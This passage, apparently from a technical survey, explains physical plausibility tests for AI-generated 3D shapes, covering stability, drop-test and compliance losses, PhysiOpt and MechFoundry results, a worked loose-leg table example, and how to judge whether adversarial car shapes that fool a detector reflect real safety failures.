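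Occlusion is correct when each ray returns the first surface it meets. Occlusion errors can make an attack look stronger than it is, as they did with SABER. These tests check only the object's place in the scene, so a cardboard car could pass all of them.

### Standing up

An object at rest on flat ground stays upright if its centre of mass is above the support polygon, the smallest convex region that contains all contact points. Mezghanni and colleagues also measure how hard it is to tip. To fall, the object must first rotate about an edge of the polygon, which lifts its centre of mass. If the centre is at height h and at horizontal distance a from the nearest edge, it rises by

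√(h² + a²) − h

For example, a wooden table might have a top 1.2 metres long, 0.8 metres wide and 4 centimetres thick. Its four legs are 70 centimetres long and 5 centimetres square, and their centres form a rectangle of 1.1 by 0.7 metres. If the feet are treated as points, the table's centre of mass is 0.66 metres above the floor (h) and 0.35 metres horizontally from the nearest tipping edge (a), so tipping the table over requires lifting its centre of mass by 8.7 centimetres.

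This formula doesn't cover what happens after a push or an uneven landing. Mezghanni, Bodrito and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Simulation Layer for Accurate 3D Modeling*, therefore drop each shape from a tenth of its height, slightly tilted, in a differentiable simulator. If β and γ are its final tilts about the two horizontal axes, the loss is

L_stab = 1 − cos β cos γ

which is 0 for an upright object and 1 for one lying on its side. The gradient passes from the simulator to the surface points and then to the latent code by MeshSDF's formula. A penalty on code distance keeps the result near the original.

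They started from 500 unstable shapes per class and used a separate physics engine to count how many became stable. The table gives percentages:

| Class | Learned stability predictor | Simulator | Simulator also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 59.8 | 62.8 | 71.8 |
| Benches | 52.4 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Tables | 67.0 | 55.6 | 68.6 |

The last column comes from a different decoder with its own 500 starting shapes, so small differences mean little. For tables, the learned predictor beat the simulator with the ordinary decoder, but it changed the shapes much more, with a Chamfer distance almost four times as large. Even the best method left more than a quarter of the shapes unstable.

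### Bearing a load

A table can stand up and still collapse under a pile of books. Engineers often measure resistance to a load by compliance, the applied forces multiplied by the displacements they cause:

C = fᵀu, where K u = f

Here f holds the forces, u the displacements, and K the stiffness matrix of the object, which depends on its shape and material. If 800 newtons push a seat down by 2 millimetres, the compliance is 1.6 joules. For a fixed load, differentiating both equations gives

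dC/dz = −uᵀ (∂K/∂z) u

so added stiffness helps most where the object deforms most.

*PhysiOpt* (Zhan, Jambon et al., 2025) builds a shape search around such a simulation. The program decodes a latent code into a field, converts the field into small cubes, each with a density, and computes how they deform under loads that the user chooses. It then carries the gradient back to the code. The team also built objects from the designs before and after the search. The seat of the original octopus-shaped chair sagged until the tentacles that serve as legs touched the ground, and an unoptimised flamingo-shaped glass tipped over under very little weight.

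Researchers disagree about how well PhysiOpt preserves a design. Zhan and colleagues describe their results as faithful to the generator's learned shapes, but *PhysGen* (2025), a competing method, argues that PhysiOpt often distorts them. In their furniture experiment, Seiler and colleagues minimised PhysiOpt's objective with plain gradient descent and got widespread distortion, which supports the criticism. However, they pushed for large reductions in compliance, and smaller adjustments may do less damage. According to MIT News' *Mixing generative AI with physics to create personal items*, PhysiOpt's objects still occasionally contain stray fragments, and the team has yet to deal with overhangs, which are difficult to 3D-print.

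PhysiOpt leaves the choice of load to the user, but MechFoundry, from November 2026, gives it to an AI agent. Given only a phrase such as "a park bench", the agent decides where people sit, how much they weigh, which parts rest on the ground and what each part is made of. It completed 50 objects in an average of 6.5 minutes each, at a cost of about $1.30.

Luo and colleagues checked the mechanics against conventional simulations of 47 objects. The median difference in displacement was between 4.6% and 6.6%, and a finer grid reduced it to about 3%. For 14 objects, the difference exceeded 10% in at least one comparison on the default grid, mostly because of thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports.

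They then optimised 17 of the generated objects without letting them grow much in volume. The strain energy, which is lower for a stiffer object under the same load, fell to between 38% and 99% of its original value. A claw hammer improved most, while a dental crown hardly changed. The search worked directly on the distance field, without a latent code. To keep the objects recognisable, it let the surface move by at most 4.5% of the object's longest side, or 4.5 centimetres for a chair 1 metre tall.

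The agent's choices are less certain than the mechanics. Two panels of language models graded its work, and both gave the supports and loads a high grade for only 24 of the 50 objects. The panels agreed only slightly better than chance, and no human experts took part. If the agent leaves out the load from a person leaning back in a chair, the optimised backrest may be too weak even though the computation is correct.

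A shape with low compliance can still break. A thin neck adds little to the total displacement but can snap, so a designer needs a limit on local stress as well. MechFoundry's simulation is static and leaves out contact between objects. It also places no manufacturing limits on the design, so someone still has to check whether a tool can reach every surface or a printer can make the overhangs.

### A table with a loose leg

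Suppose a search moves the code of the wooden table by 0.1, and a 1-centimetre gap opens between one leg and the top. The leg still stands on the floor in the right place.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eikonal loss | passes | the field can be the exact distance to a solid in two pieces |
| Closed surface | passes | each piece is closed |
| Number of pieces | fails | there are two, if the grid is fine enough to show the gap |
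| Thickness | passes | the leg is still 5 centimetres thick |
| Code distance | passes | SHIFT3D's codes moved about twice as far |
| Distance to known tables | passes | a gap of 1 centimetre hardly changes it |
| Overlap and ground contact | passes | all four feet are on the floor |
| Balance and drop test | passes | both treat the leg as attached |
| Compliance | uncertain | it depends on the grid and the load |

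Lipschitz regularisation doesn't prevent the gap either. At the top of the leg, the field changes from −2.5 centimetres to +0.5, a change of 3 centimetres. The Lipschitz constant used by Liu and colleagues limits how fast the field changes with position as well as with the code, so it must be at least 1 for an accurate distance function. With positions in metres, a code change of 0.1 can therefore alter the field by 10 centimetres, which is more than enough to open the gap.

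The connectivity loss detects the loose leg. The signed distance is −2.5 centimetres at its lowest inside the leg and +0.5 in the middle of the gap, so the loose leg adds 3 centimetres to the loss. A grid with 32 points along the table's length can miss the gap because the points are almost 4 centimetres apart. With 256 points, the spacing is half a centimetre, which is fine enough to detect the gap.

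The drop test misses the gap because its simulator keeps the distance between any two points of the object fixed, so the leg moves with the top as if a rod joined them. Mezghanni, Bodrito and colleagues address this in the *Supplementary Material* (2022) to their simulation work by optimising stability first and then reducing the connectivity loss in a second search.

With one leg loose, the table stands on the other three. Its centre of mass is only 2.4 centimetres inside the support triangle, and has to rise just 0.4 millimetres for the table to tip, instead of 8.7 centimetres. If the wood weighs 600 kilograms per cubic metre, just under a kilogram on the unsupported corner is enough to tip the top onto the loose leg.

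A load simulation would reveal the weak corner if it put a load there and resolved the gap. For a table of this length, MechFoundry's default grid has 1.8-centimetre cells. Its density formula gives 0.25 in the middle of the gap, so the simulation would treat the air there as material with a quarter of the wood's stiffness. The grid could also miss the gap entirely. Counting the pieces on a fine grid is therefore the most reliable test here, and it is also among the tests that need the least computation.

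### When a detector misses a car that nobody would build

If SHIFT3D finds a car shape that a detector misses, the miss may be a safety failure even if no manufacturer would make that car. It depends on which plausibility requirement the shape violates.

If the deformed car overlaps a wall, hovers above the road or consists of floating fragments, the scan shows a situation that won't occur in real traffic. If the detector misses that car, the miss is an artefact of the test. The same applies if a poor distance field makes the simulated beams stop in the wrong places. The engineer should repair the shape and run the detector again before drawing any conclusion.

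A solid can be physically plausible even if it looks unlike known cars, because roads contain many vehicles that no factory built in that form. Some have been in accidents, some carry bulky loads, and others are home-made. A self-driving vehicle must not hit any of them. An object also doesn't have to be strong to be dangerous, since a crushed car would fail a stiffness test and still block a lane.

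The detector's low score for "vehicle" may be correct for a strangely shaped object, provided that another part of the system registers an obstacle. The low score is a safety failure if the whole system would drive into the object, and establishing that requires testing the system over a full drive.

A miss on a truly impossible shape can also point to a real weakness. To confirm this, the developer needs a buildable shape that triggers the same failure. SHIFT3D tried to do this by searching for similar real cars.

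### Exploring beyond known shapes

The strongest reason to search beyond the known shapes is to find failures. A training set contains only what its makers happened to collect, so a search that stays close to it will mostly test a detector on cars like those it was trained on. Designers also have reason to search further, because they want shapes that don't exist yet.

Physical tests make such exploration less risky because they don't depend on what earlier objects looked like. When Mezghanni and colleagues stabilised chairs with their simulator, the chairs stayed on average 91% as far from the training examples as before, compared with 84% when they used the learned stability predictor. The researchers argue that such predictors pull shapes towards stable designs like those in their training data, whereas a simulator does not.

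Keeping deformed shapes within the range of known shapes keeps the inputs to the decoder and any drag predictor close to their training data, where the models are more reliable. It also keeps the correct label clear. If people can't agree that an object is a car, a detector's low score for "car" is weak evidence of an error.

Resemblance also covers requirements that nobody has written down. A car without wheels can have a perfect distance field, form a single thick solid, rest on the ground and be very stiff, and be implausible only because cars have wheels. An engineer could add a test for wheels, but doors, windows and seats would need tests too. A learned prior enforces many of these requirements at once, though imperfectly.

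For drag reduction, staying close to the predictor's training data is the better default, because the result should be a usable car and the predictor is reliable only near that data. A search for detector failures can range more widely, provided that it automatically discards overlapping and disconnected shapes and a person reviews the rest.
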